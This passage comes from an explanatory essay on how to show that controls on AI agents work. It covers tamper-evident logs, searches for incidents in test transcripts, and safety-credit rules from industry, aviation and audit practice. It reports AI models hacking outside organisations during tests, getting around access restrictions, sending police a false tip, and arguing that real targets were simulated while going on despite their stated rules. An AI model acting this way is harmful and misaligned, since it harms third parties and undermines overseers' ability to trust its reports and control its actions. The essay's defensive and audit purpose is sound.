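- The agent carried out a particular action.
- The agent never deleted anything, if the record is complete.

### Refusals and actions

A recorded refusal is direct evidence from live use that a boundary stopped an agent's attempt. If the server records every deletion command, whether allowed or refused, the company can estimate how often agents attempt deletions through that route and how often the boundary fails there.

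A log with no refusals is harder to interpret. The agent may never have tried to delete anything, or the server may have stopped recording refusals. To tell which, the company can use the agent's credential to send a forbidden command each day to a practice table with the same permissions. If the log doesn't show that refusal, either the limit or the logging has failed.

Evidence that an action took place depends on which program made the record. The agent's own software can record that it sent a command, but the database server is better placed to record what the command changed. People can easily confuse the two when they count the damage. In the first version of *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its research model had broken into several neighboring systems. A day later, it corrected this to say that the model had tried to get into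 several and had succeeded with one. Anthropic made the mistake even though it had the transcript, the step-by-step log of the model's text, commands and results.

### When a missing entry means that nothing happened

The company would most like to show that the agent never deleted anything. This is also the hardest claim to support, because a log with no deletions looks the same whether the agent deleted nothing or its deletions weren't recorded.

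The company has to log activity on every route the agent could use to destroy the data. The database server's log covers only commands that reach the server, so an agent that can also use the hosting service's control panel could destroy the data without leaving an entry in that log.

An enforced constraint can close this gap. In the system He and Yu describe, the agent has no credentials of its own. It submits proposals, and a separate program called a broker carries out the approved ones. The infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, so a complete record of the broker's actions is a complete record of changes. This holds only if no request can go around the broker, the same condition Anderson set for a reference monitor.

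The record also has to be protected from the agent. He and Yu assume that the agent may be faulty or under an attacker's control, and they keep the log among the trusted parts of the system, where the agent cannot write to it. They acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a source authorized to supply evidence can use it to sign false evidence, which the system will accept as genuine.

Even if the agent can't edit the log, an administrator or intruder may still be able to, so the company needs a way to detect changes. Somebody also has to examine the log soon enough for the result to be useful.

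### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version starts from zero. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of rows in the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The second entry below gives 12 × 7 + 40 = 124, so its fingerprint is 24.

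| Original entry | Fingerprint | Entry after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed 12 rows | 12 | Changed 12 rows | 12 |
| Deleted 40 rows | 24 | Deleted 4 rows | 88 |
| Changed 7 rows | 75 | Changed 7 rows | 23 |

Suppose someone changes "40" to "4" but doesn't update the stored fingerprints. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 88 where the log has 24, and knows the record has been altered.

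A more careful forger would recalculate all the later fingerprints too. The altered log would then be consistent and end in 23. The auditor could detect this only if someone had saved the original final fingerprint, 75, where the forger couldn't change it. The saved copy also protects against cutting entries off the end, since the first two entries still form a valid chain without the third.

A forger could defeat the toy rule by changing the last entry to "Changed 59 rows," which brings the final fingerprint back to 75. Modern cryptographic hash functions are designed to prevent this, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry that works against them.

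A hash chain protects only what the software records, so an unrecorded action leaves no break in the chain. A false entry gets a valid fingerprint like any other. A forger can also rewrite anything added since the company last saved a fingerprint elsewhere.

### What agent software records

Few agent projects keep records of this quality. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 70 publicly available projects from a list fixed on March 23, 2026. Of these, 40% had no audit trail, 35% had basic text logs, and 20% kept structured records of who did what and when. Only 5%, or three or four projects, had tamper-evident records.

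By comparison, only 17% of the projects ran agents with no isolation. More projects had some kind of barrier than had records good enough to show whether it worked. However, the most common barrier, running the agent's commands as a separate process, is fairly weak.

AI agents helped Hu find the relevant code, and human researchers made the final judgments. The researchers rechecked 15 of the projects and agreed on 94% of the classifications before discussing the rest. The sample is mostly open-source software, and it weights little-used and popular projects equally. A company can also add its own logging to any of these tools. The survey is therefore better evidence of what agent software provides than of what companies record when they use it.

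### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026 show how much what a log can prove depends on the person or program examining it. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company announced three incidents on July 30 after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that had been online. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was about to investigate the incidents independently. They included the fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

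About seven months passed between the event and its discovery, and SecurityWeek gives the same dates. The transcript existed throughout that time, so the failure was in finding and reading it. Even the July review for this kind of event left the transcript out because the searchers had an incomplete list of which runs had been online.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity."

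### What "no others found" is worth

Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so Anthropic's result can't rule out a search that bad by the usual 5% standard. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents before it began the wider search, so they were not a blind test.

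A better check would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who design the search. If the search caught all of 300 planted incidents, the rule of three would put the miss rate for similar incidents below 1%.

The search could have missed an incident at either stage. The first scan excluded about 472 million transcripts, so an incident without an obvious sign of internet access would not have been reviewed. The reviewer at the next stage was an AI model, and AI monitors can be misled by the reasoning they read.

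The September result also covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity." Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later on October 9, described further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged them significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and said their real-world impact was minimal. They don't contradict the September result, but shortening that result to "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

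In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. The tip was dated July 18, and Anthropic disclosed it publicly on October 9. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police had treated the tip as spam and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." When delays last weeks or months, a developer can't conclude much from the fact that nobody has yet found an incident in the most recent quarter.

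A developer's own transcripts also leave out tests that other organizations run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs at AISI in which Mythos 5 acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover those runs.

METR (2026) was more careful in describing a search of its own evaluations. On August 31 it wrote that it had done an initial scan and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This wording describes the evidence METR had at the time and doesn't rule out that something happened. To judge how strong such evidence is, a reader would need to know which records the search covered, how serious an event had to be to count, and how many planted incidents the search caught.

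Continuous monitoring should shorten the delays. In its July statement, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic promised to expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts for unexpected behavior. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The January incident supports this, since Anthropic had the record but took seven months to find the break-in.

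### The agent's own account

The commands and results in a transcript help establish what the agent did. The transcript also shows what reasoning the model wrote, but that reasoning may not explain why it acted.

In July, Anthropic relied on that reasoning when it wrote that Claude had been acting on a "false belief" about its surroundings. Anthropic later called that claim too strong.

During the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning gave little hint that it could recognize signs of a real system, though it evidently could. Anthropic showed the results of the model's commands from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

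Asking the model directly did not settle the matter either. Researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to publishing the malicious package, but almost never by the time it published. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

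When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

A model's statements about what it would do are no more reliable. Researchers asked the internal research model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It indicated that it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. Its actions did not strictly contradict its answers, but its stated rule could not protect anyone while the model decided which targets were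 real.

An admission of fault needs the same caution. The research model conceded at least some bias every time investigators asked about it, but in the exchange Anthropic published, the question had already described the bias in detail. Anthropic found that the wording of questions changed the answers. The model also had no separate memory of what had happened. It generated each answer from the transcript, which the investigators already had, so its agreement added no independent evidence.

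The database company can find out whether its agent deleted anything without knowing what the agent believed. If the agent reports that it deleted nothing but the server's log contains a deletion, the company should believe the log, provided that the agent could not write to it. Because researchers have the most experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and follow-up answers, Anthropic still trusts these more than its other methods, such as rerunning edited transcripts or studying the model's internal activity. That may be sensible when the aim is to understand why a model acted.

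## How safety certification treats instructions and barriers

Regulators of factories, power stations and aircraft have been deciding how far to trust instructions for much longer than AI developers have. They decide how much credit to give each safeguard, meaning how much risk reduction an assessor will attribute to it. A rule telling workers to keep their hands away from a blade and a guard that covers the blade both prevent some injuries, but they rarely get the same credit.

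### Ranking the controls

The best-known ranking is the hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), from the US government's research institute for workplace safety, has five levels. For a workshop that strips paint with a toxic solvent, they might be:

1. Elimination: stop stripping paint.
2. Substitution: use a harmless solvent.
3. Engineering controls: install a hood that draws the vapor away.
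4. Administrative controls: train the workers and limit their time near the solvent.
5. Personal protective equipment: give them respirators.

NIOSH prefers elimination, substitution and engineering controls because they work "without significant human interaction." It adds that administrative controls and personal protective equipment can also be effective, but they depend on people following a rule or wearing a mask every time.

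The database company's options fit the same order. Giving the agent a disposable copy of the data would eliminate the hazard, a credential that cannot delete is an engineering control, and a prompt that forbids deletion is an administrative one. The hierarchy ranks which option to try first but doesn't measure how much safer each step makes the data.

ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, sets out a three-step method. Designers first make the machine itself safe, for example by leaving a gap too narrow for a finger. They then add guards and other protective devices. Warnings, signs and the manual, which the standard calls "information for use," cover only the risks that remain. The standard uses this order because safety built into a machine tends to last, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions.

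### Do warnings reduce risk?

Medical device makers follow a similar order under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Safe design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information and training. The EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems.

European rules have changed on whether the last step, giving users safety information, reduces risk. Under an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers were not to count this information as reducing risk any further. The reason was that the EU directive then in force required manufacturers to inform users of the risks left after all the safety measures, so the information could not itself be one of those measures.

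The ban on claiming any risk reduction for an instruction was hard to defend, because a label telling doctors not to use a device on patients with pacemakers will presumably save some of those patients. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which replaced the directive, lists safety information and training third in its order of priority, and separately requires manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks. European editions of ISO 14971 since 2019 have dropped the ban. A manufacturer can now claim some risk reduction for an instruction, but the standard requires it to verify that each risk control measure is effective. It still can't claim any reduction for merely disclosing a remaining risk.

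Anthropic's reruns of its incident transcripts point the same way, since a rule changed what Opus 4.7 did far more than a fact did.

### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the idea to whole power stations. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) asks operators to secure safety by measures as near as possible to the top of this list:

1. Passive measures, which need no control system, moving safety equipment or human action.
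2. Engineered measures that start automatically.
3. Engineered measures that a person has to start.
4. Administrative measures, such as operating procedures.
5. Measures that reduce the harm afterward, such as filters.

A thick concrete shield is passive, so nobody has to remember to switch it on. An Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors describes administrative measures as an option where an engineered control is impossible or not reasonably practicable.

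ONR puts inherent safety above the whole list. Inherent safety means avoiding the hazard instead of controlling it, such as by designing a vessel so that the nuclear material inside cannot start a chain reaction.

Operators can combine measures from the top of the list with lower ones. ONR wants several independent barriers, and where a safety function depends on a human action, it wants the operator to classify that action by its importance to safety, much as the operator would classify a pump or a valve. An instruction can therefore be an important part of a nuclear safety case, provided the operator treats it as something that might fail.

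ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps the ranking of safety measures from passive to administrative. It also calls for operators to demonstrate "practical elimination" of accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. An operator can show either that the sequence of events is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. The second option requires evidence about both how often the sequence would occur and how good the safety measures are, so a long record without an accident would not be enough.

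### Putting numbers on each layer

Chemical plants and refineries go further and quantify how much each safeguard reduces risk. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), often alongside IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries. An engineer takes one accident scenario, estimates how often it would start, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

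Not every safeguard counts as a layer. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, attributes four requirements to IEC 61511: independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. In practice, engineers need to establish three things:

- The layer is effective. It is big enough, fast enough and strong enough to stop this particular accident, and it works as often as the calculation assumes.
- It is independent of whatever started the accident and of every other layer in the calculation.
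- It is auditable. The plant tests and maintains it, and keeps records that someone else can check.

Training does not meet these conditions, and in its teaching slides on layer of protection analysis (LOPA), Purdue University tells engineers not to count it as a layer. A trained operator's response to an alarm can count if somebody is always present to notice the alarm, the operator has a procedure to follow, and about 20 minutes remain before the situation becomes hazardous.

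The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in 10. HSE accepts no failure rate lower than one in 100, which may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring of those arrangements.

Engineers can evidently overrate barriers as well as instructions. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives a typical failure probability of one in 100 for a relief valve, which opens by itself to release excess pressure. The first LOPA textbook, published in 2001, gave one in 1,000, but the committee writing a companion volume later concluded from industry data that this was ten times too optimistic. Bridges and Dowell helped originate LOPA and now consult on it.

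Suppose that pressure in a tank rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An alarm tells the operator to shut off the supply, and the tank also has a relief valve. If the layers are independent, the results are:

| Layers counted | Calculation | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator only | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Relief valve only | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
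| Both | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The operator makes the tank ten times safer, with or without the relief valve, while the valve makes it 100 times safer. Even an operator who meets the best figure from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would only match an ordinary relief valve.

### Why a second instruction earns nothing

If the first alarm fails one time in 10, giving the operator a second alarm with its own procedure would cut that to one in 100 only if the two failed independently. In that case, the accident rate with the valve would fall to 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

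The multiplication is wrong because both alarms depend on the same person. The probability that both fail is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails, given that the first failed).

An operator who missed the first alarm may be away from the desk, overwhelmed or convinced that the sensor is broken, and is then likely to miss the second too. If the first alarm has a 0.1 chance of failing and the second always fails when the first does, the chance of both failing is 0.1 × 1, the same as with one alarm.

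Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes. A second alarm that rescues the situation half the time would cut the failure rate to one in 20. LOPA still gives it no credit, because its simple multiplication is valid only for independent layers. According to Bridges and colleagues, engineers cannot count the same work group more than once in a scenario, even if a different member of the shift responds to the second alarm. Engineers need a more detailed method to estimate the partial benefit.

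Adding alarms can do harm. HSE warns against presenting more alarms than an operator can act on. Similarly, Claude Code's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as the number of permission prompts grew.

Engineers have also been tempted to count equipment twice. The LOPA paper includes a first-hand account of companies presenting a single automatic shutdown system, with two sensors and two valves connected to one controller, as two systems. This improves the calculated result, but a fault in the shared controller would disable both supposed systems.

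### A valve that depends on a tag

The relief valve's figure of one in 100 also applies only when the pipes on both sides of it are open. Many relief valves have a block valve before or after them, which maintenance workers close while they remove the relief valve for testing. If they forget to reopen it, the relief valve cannot protect the tank. Plants usually guard against this with a seal and a tag saying that the block valve must stay open.

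In studies by several companies, relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. Workers had left the block valve closed in about 1–4% of cases, even with the tag in place, so the instruction on the tag was often less reliable than the relief valve.

The committee therefore set the failure probability for a relief valve with ordinary tagged block valves at one in 10. The two worst figures add up to 6%, which the committee presumably rounded up to 10% because its method works in powers of ten. In the example, the valve alone would then allow an accident once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, which is no better than the operator.

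A plant can recover the lost credit by showing through independent audits that workers leave the block valve closed less than 0.5% of the time. By the rule of three, that would take about 600 independent inspections without finding a closed valve. Alternatively, the plant can replace the instruction with a mechanism, such as a three-way valve that always leaves one path open, or position switches that prevent the plant from starting while a block valve is closed.

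A similar problem arises when an agent's sandbox is secure only if an administrator remembers to close the network before each test. An analyst using LOPA would assess the sandbox and the administrator's reminder as one layer. Anthropic and Irregular's test environment would have failed that assessment even if the isolation software had no flaws.

### Figures from a handbook

LOPA's numbers can look more exact than they are. Its originators intended it to give an answer to the nearest power of ten, and they complain that users take figures from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them. If a plant's records show that a valve is damaged at every inspection, the plant cannot keep using a failure probability of one in 100 for it.

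In most plants, even less evidence supports the failure rate assumed for human operators. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have a program for testing equipment but none for testing how people respond to critical alarms. They also find that the guidebook meant to cover this lacks instructions for measuring the failure rate. Plants therefore usually adopt the one-in-10 failure rate for operators as a cautious convention, without measuring it.

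They also want plants to report whenever an accident sequence reaches the last one or two layers or somebody finds a layer out of action. They expect 20 to 100 such near misses for each loss, but the industry reports about two. The equivalent for an AI agent is a log of refused actions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when an assessor relies too much on a human response. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down unnecessarily.

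Boeing considered this possibility and rated it a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, explains that the rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorized procedure for switching off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

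In LOPA, an operator's response is a separate term with its own chance of failure. Here the assumed pilot response lowered the severity rating, which determined how strict the safety requirements were for the rest of the system. The rating did not include a probability that pilots would respond late or wrongly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions, traced the assumed pilot response time to guidance for test flights. The guidance often allows one second to recognize a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move little more than one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

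The panel found no studies that supported those times. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found that they responded much more slowly, even to events they expected. The panel also pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect a fault. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second.

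Boeing had some contrary evidence. A report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, and had judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing did not share this with the FAA or its customers, and had no legal duty to do so.

In the simulator tests behind the hazard rating, Boeing reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real failure, that fault would also shake the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

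In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault on the airplane's previous flight and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who recognized the problem. The assumed response was therefore possible, but only one of the two crews saved the airplane.

In November the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the written procedure. The directive described the signs of the fault and told pilots to turn off the stabilizer's electric power and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, killing 157 people. Flight data suggest that its crew turned the power off, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The power appears to have been on again shortly before the crash,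 and MCAS activated again.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights. The agency presented this as a finding about the certification process, noting that experts generally hold that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

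The eventual fix relied much more on design. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS now compares two sensors before it activates, activates only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes an order requiring four design changes, including the new software. The safety argument still included training, and pilots had to complete special simulator sessions, but safety after a single sensor failure no longer depended entirely on the crew.

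The wider question of how to check assumptions about pilots took longer to address. In its summary of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) deferred the NTSB's recommendations on this question to a future plan for research and possible rule changes. In December 2025, the industry association GAMA published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, which gives guidance on who should take part in such tests.

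### Is a model like an operator?

Instructions to a model, like instructions to an operator, usually work but sometimes don't. This might suggest giving a prompt the same credit as an operator, one in 10, though there are arguments for giving it more or less.

The first argument for giving instructions less credit is that models change much faster than people, as the spread of misuse rates in Anthropic's Siren tests showed. A plant's operators will probably make mistakes about as often next year as this year if their training and equipment stay the same, but a rate measured on one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version.

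Copies of a model also share their faults, so a wording that misleads one copy may mislead every copy in use at once. Operators at 100 plants, by contrast, will misread an alarm on different days and for different reasons. Operators also seldom have to deal with someone deliberately sending them false instructions, whereas an agent may whenever it reads an email.

The argument for more credit is that a developer can test a model far more thoroughly than a plant can test an operator. An operator who practiced an emergency once a month would need 25 years to complete the 300 trials that the rule of three requires to show a failure rate below one in 100, and would have changed considerably by then. A developer can run 300 trials of a model in an afternoon and repeat them for each new version. In principle, developers could have better evidence of a prompt's effect than most plants have of their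 operators' reliability.

The 737 MAX review's objection to test pilots limits this advantage, because a model that recognizes a test is like a pilot who knows which fault is coming. Human error rates are also less certain than the comparison implies. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular system. Pilots' work has also changed since the three-second reaction time was set. The international panel traced that figure back decades, to when crews constantly watched the autopilot.

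More fundamentally, the operator in the tank example protects against a fault that started elsewhere. When an agent tries to delete a database, the agent itself is the source of the danger, and the prompt is addressed to that same agent. LOPA requires a layer to be independent of whatever started the accident, so a prompt gets no credit as a layer, however well it works.

The prompt can still affect the result through the starting frequency in the calculation. If tests and records show that an agent with this prompt attempts a deletion 0.1 times a year, the company can start from 0.1. A credential that fails one time in 100 then reduces deletions to 0.001 a year. Counting the prompt as a layer too would count its effect twice, because the 0.1 already includes it. LOPA requires evidence for the starting frequency as well as the layers, so the company would have to measure that frequency again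 whenever the model changed.

An AI monitor that is a copy of the agent's own model is similar to a colleague on the same shift, and it would get no separate credit under the work-group rule either.

The comparison is also limited for barriers, because a capable agent may search for a gap in its boundary, whereas rising pressure doesn't search for a block valve that someone left closed.

The table compares the credit that each regime gives to instructions. Only LOPA puts a number on it.

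| Regime | Rule | Credit given to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety: hierarchy of controls | Eliminate, substitute or engineer out the hazard before relying on people | Fourth of five levels, with no numerical value |
| Machinery: ISO 12100 | Safe design, then guards, then information for use | Last, and only for the risks that remain |
| Medical devices: ISO 14971 and EU rules | Safe design, then protective measures, then safety information and training | None under the 2012 European edition; some now, if the manufacturer verifies that the instruction works |
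| Nuclear power: ONR principles | Passive, then automatic, then manually started, then administrative measures | Below all engineered measures, but allowed as one of several barriers |
| Process industry: LOPA | A layer must be effective, independent and auditable | None for training; usually a tenfold reduction for an operator's response to an alarm, a hundredfold at best, and only once per scenario |
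| Aviation: FAA guidance as Boeing applied it to the 737 MAX | Manufacturers could assume that pilots would respond correctly and at once | Enough to lower the hazard rating, with no allowance for a late or wrong response |

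## How auditors prove that a control worked

A plant should get the hundredfold credit for a relief valve only if it has one and keeps it working, and someone outside the plant has to check that. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this kind of check. They use "control" to mean any step that stops or catches an error, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment above $10,000.

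### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, separates two properties:

- Design effectiveness: the control would prevent or detect a serious error if people with the right authority and competence carried it out as prescribed.
- Operating effectiveness: the control actually runs as designed, and the person running it has that authority and competence.

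The payment rule is badly designed if a clerk can split a $30,000 invoice into four payments of $7,500. If the manager approves every payment without checking it, the design may be fine but the control isn't operating.

A prompt that forbids deletion does well on design, because the definition assumes that whoever performs the control does it properly, and an agent whose model obeys the prompt deletes nothing. The doubt is all about operation, because the company would have to show that the model obeyed in every run. With a credential without deletion rights, the auditor only has to establish for operation that the server enforced the same rights throughout the period.

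### Asking, watching, reading, redoing

Auditors have four main ways to test a control. The PCAOB ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

1. Inquiry: ask the manager whether she approves large payments.
2. Observation: watch her do it.
3. Inspection: read the approval records.
4. Re-performance: take a payment and carry out the check again independently.

Under the standard, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective, with one exception. If an auditor tested a control in October, for example, and the risk that it has since stopped working is low, inquiry alone may sometimes be enough to extend the result to the end of December.

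Each higher-ranked kind of evidence relies less on someone else's account. Staff may tell an auditor what the procedure manual says instead of what they do, and they may be more careful while an auditor is watching, which is the human version of evaluation awareness. A signature on file shows that someone signed, but not that they read the invoice.

Several of the PCAOB's other rules would be useful for AI agents. Auditors get more evidence from testing over a longer period and from testing closer to the date of the company's own assessment, so they have to balance the two. They should vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. They may treat an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, but only if the company also controls the underlying computer systems, including who can change the program.

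A weakness in a company's controls is severe if it has a reasonable possibility of causing a serious error, even if it has not caused one yet. One such weakness prevents the auditor from calling the controls effective. By this standard, the controls in Anthropic's tests with Irregular failed from the day the network was open, whether or not Claude ever used it.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, because the aim is reasonable assurance about a company's accounts, and a single unapproved payment rarely makes those accounts misleading. This rule transfers less well to AI systems, because an agent may need only one open connection to do what the control was meant to prevent.

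### SOC 2 reports

Software companies more often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, and the company picks its own controls to meet them.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. A company that blocked its agents' network access the day before the examination could get a clean Type 1 report on that control, but it would need evidence from the whole period for a Type 2 report.

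Auditors usually test a sample of the events in the period rather than all of them. They first obtain a list of every event, such as every change to the firewall, and check that the list is complete. Firms differ, but a common sample size is about 25 items for a daily control and 25 to 60 for one that runs many times a day. By the rule of three, if 25 randomly chosen items contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, and with 60 items it could be 5%.

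An auditor may test an automated control with a single case of each kind, because a program should treat identical cases the same way. Most of the assurance then comes from evidence that nobody changed the program during the audit period.

When a sampled item fails, the accountant reports an exception, for instance that the company removed departing employees' access late in two cases out of 25. The company can add an explanation, which the accountant doesn't audit. Exceptions don't always change the overall opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion may miss them. If the failures mean the company did not meet one of the criteria, the accountant qualifies the opinion.

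A report's scope matters as much as its exceptions. A company can exclude a supplier's controls from its report if it discloses the exclusion. An AI developer could therefore have a clean Type 2 report that leaves out the partner hosting its security tests. A clean report could also include no controls on agents' network access.

### Common Criteria certificates

A SOC 2 report describes how an organization runs its controls. A Common Criteria certificate covers a product, such as a firewall or an operating system, and evaluators try to break the product as part of the certification process.

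The vendor starts with a security target, a document that specifies the exact product and version, the threats it should resist, what the vendor assumes about the product's surroundings, and the security functions the vendor claims. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national certification body issues the certificate. The seven assurance levels describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product, not how much the product protects, so a vendor can claim very little and still reach a high level.

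The laboratory scales its search for vulnerabilities to an assumed attacker. The product must resist an attacker with "basic" potential at levels two and three, "enhanced-basic" at level four, "moderate" at level five, and "high" at the top two levels. Evaluators decide which attackers could carry out an attack by adding up points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A total of up to 9 counts as basic, and 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic.

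Suppose that an attack takes a human expert a month, and that an AI agent later lets a merely competent person do the same in a week:

| Factor | Expert alone | Competent person with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
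| Total | 11 | 5 |

A product certified at level two would pass with a score of 11 because the attack is beyond a basic attacker. The same product, with its code unchanged, would fail with a score of 5.

Critics usually complain that these certificates cover only the configuration the laboratory tested. A customer who switches on an extra feature, or installs a security update that the certification body has not reviewed, is strictly speaking using an uncertified product. Whether a product passes can also depend heavily on what the requirements assume about its users. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a level-four certificate in 2002 under requirements written for users who were not hostile, but an organization that wants to contain an agent needs requirements that assume the agent is hostile.

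A security target requires a vendor to state which version of the product is covered, what kind of attacker it is meant to resist and what assumptions the security claims depend on. Developers of AI agents seldom publish all three for a sandbox. Buyers can still fairly be criticized if they treat a certificate as a general endorsement.

### "Our agents cannot reach the internet"

An auditor would first ask the developer to narrow this claim. A testable version might be that, from July 1 to September 30, no agent in the company's security tests could open a connection to any address except the service that runs the model. The auditor could then gather evidence at each level of the ranking:

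| Method | What the auditor would accept | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Separate interviews with the developer's engineers and with any partner that hosts the tests | Everyone may share the same mistake |
| Observation | Watching an engineer start a run and seeing an outside connection fail | The engineer may have prepared that run for the visit |
| Inspection | The live network rules, their full change history for the quarter, and records of refused connections | The rules may not apply to every machine |
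| Re-performance | The auditor's own attempts to connect, from test machines chosen at random, on days not announced in advance | The auditor may not think of every route |

Inquiry would have failed in the case of Anthropic and Irregular, because each would have sincerely given the auditor a wrong answer that supported the other's. Re-performance would have exposed the error.

The auditor also needs a complete list of test runs to sample from. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one because its list of online runs was incomplete. The auditor could check the developer's list against a record kept for another purpose, such as the bills for computing time.

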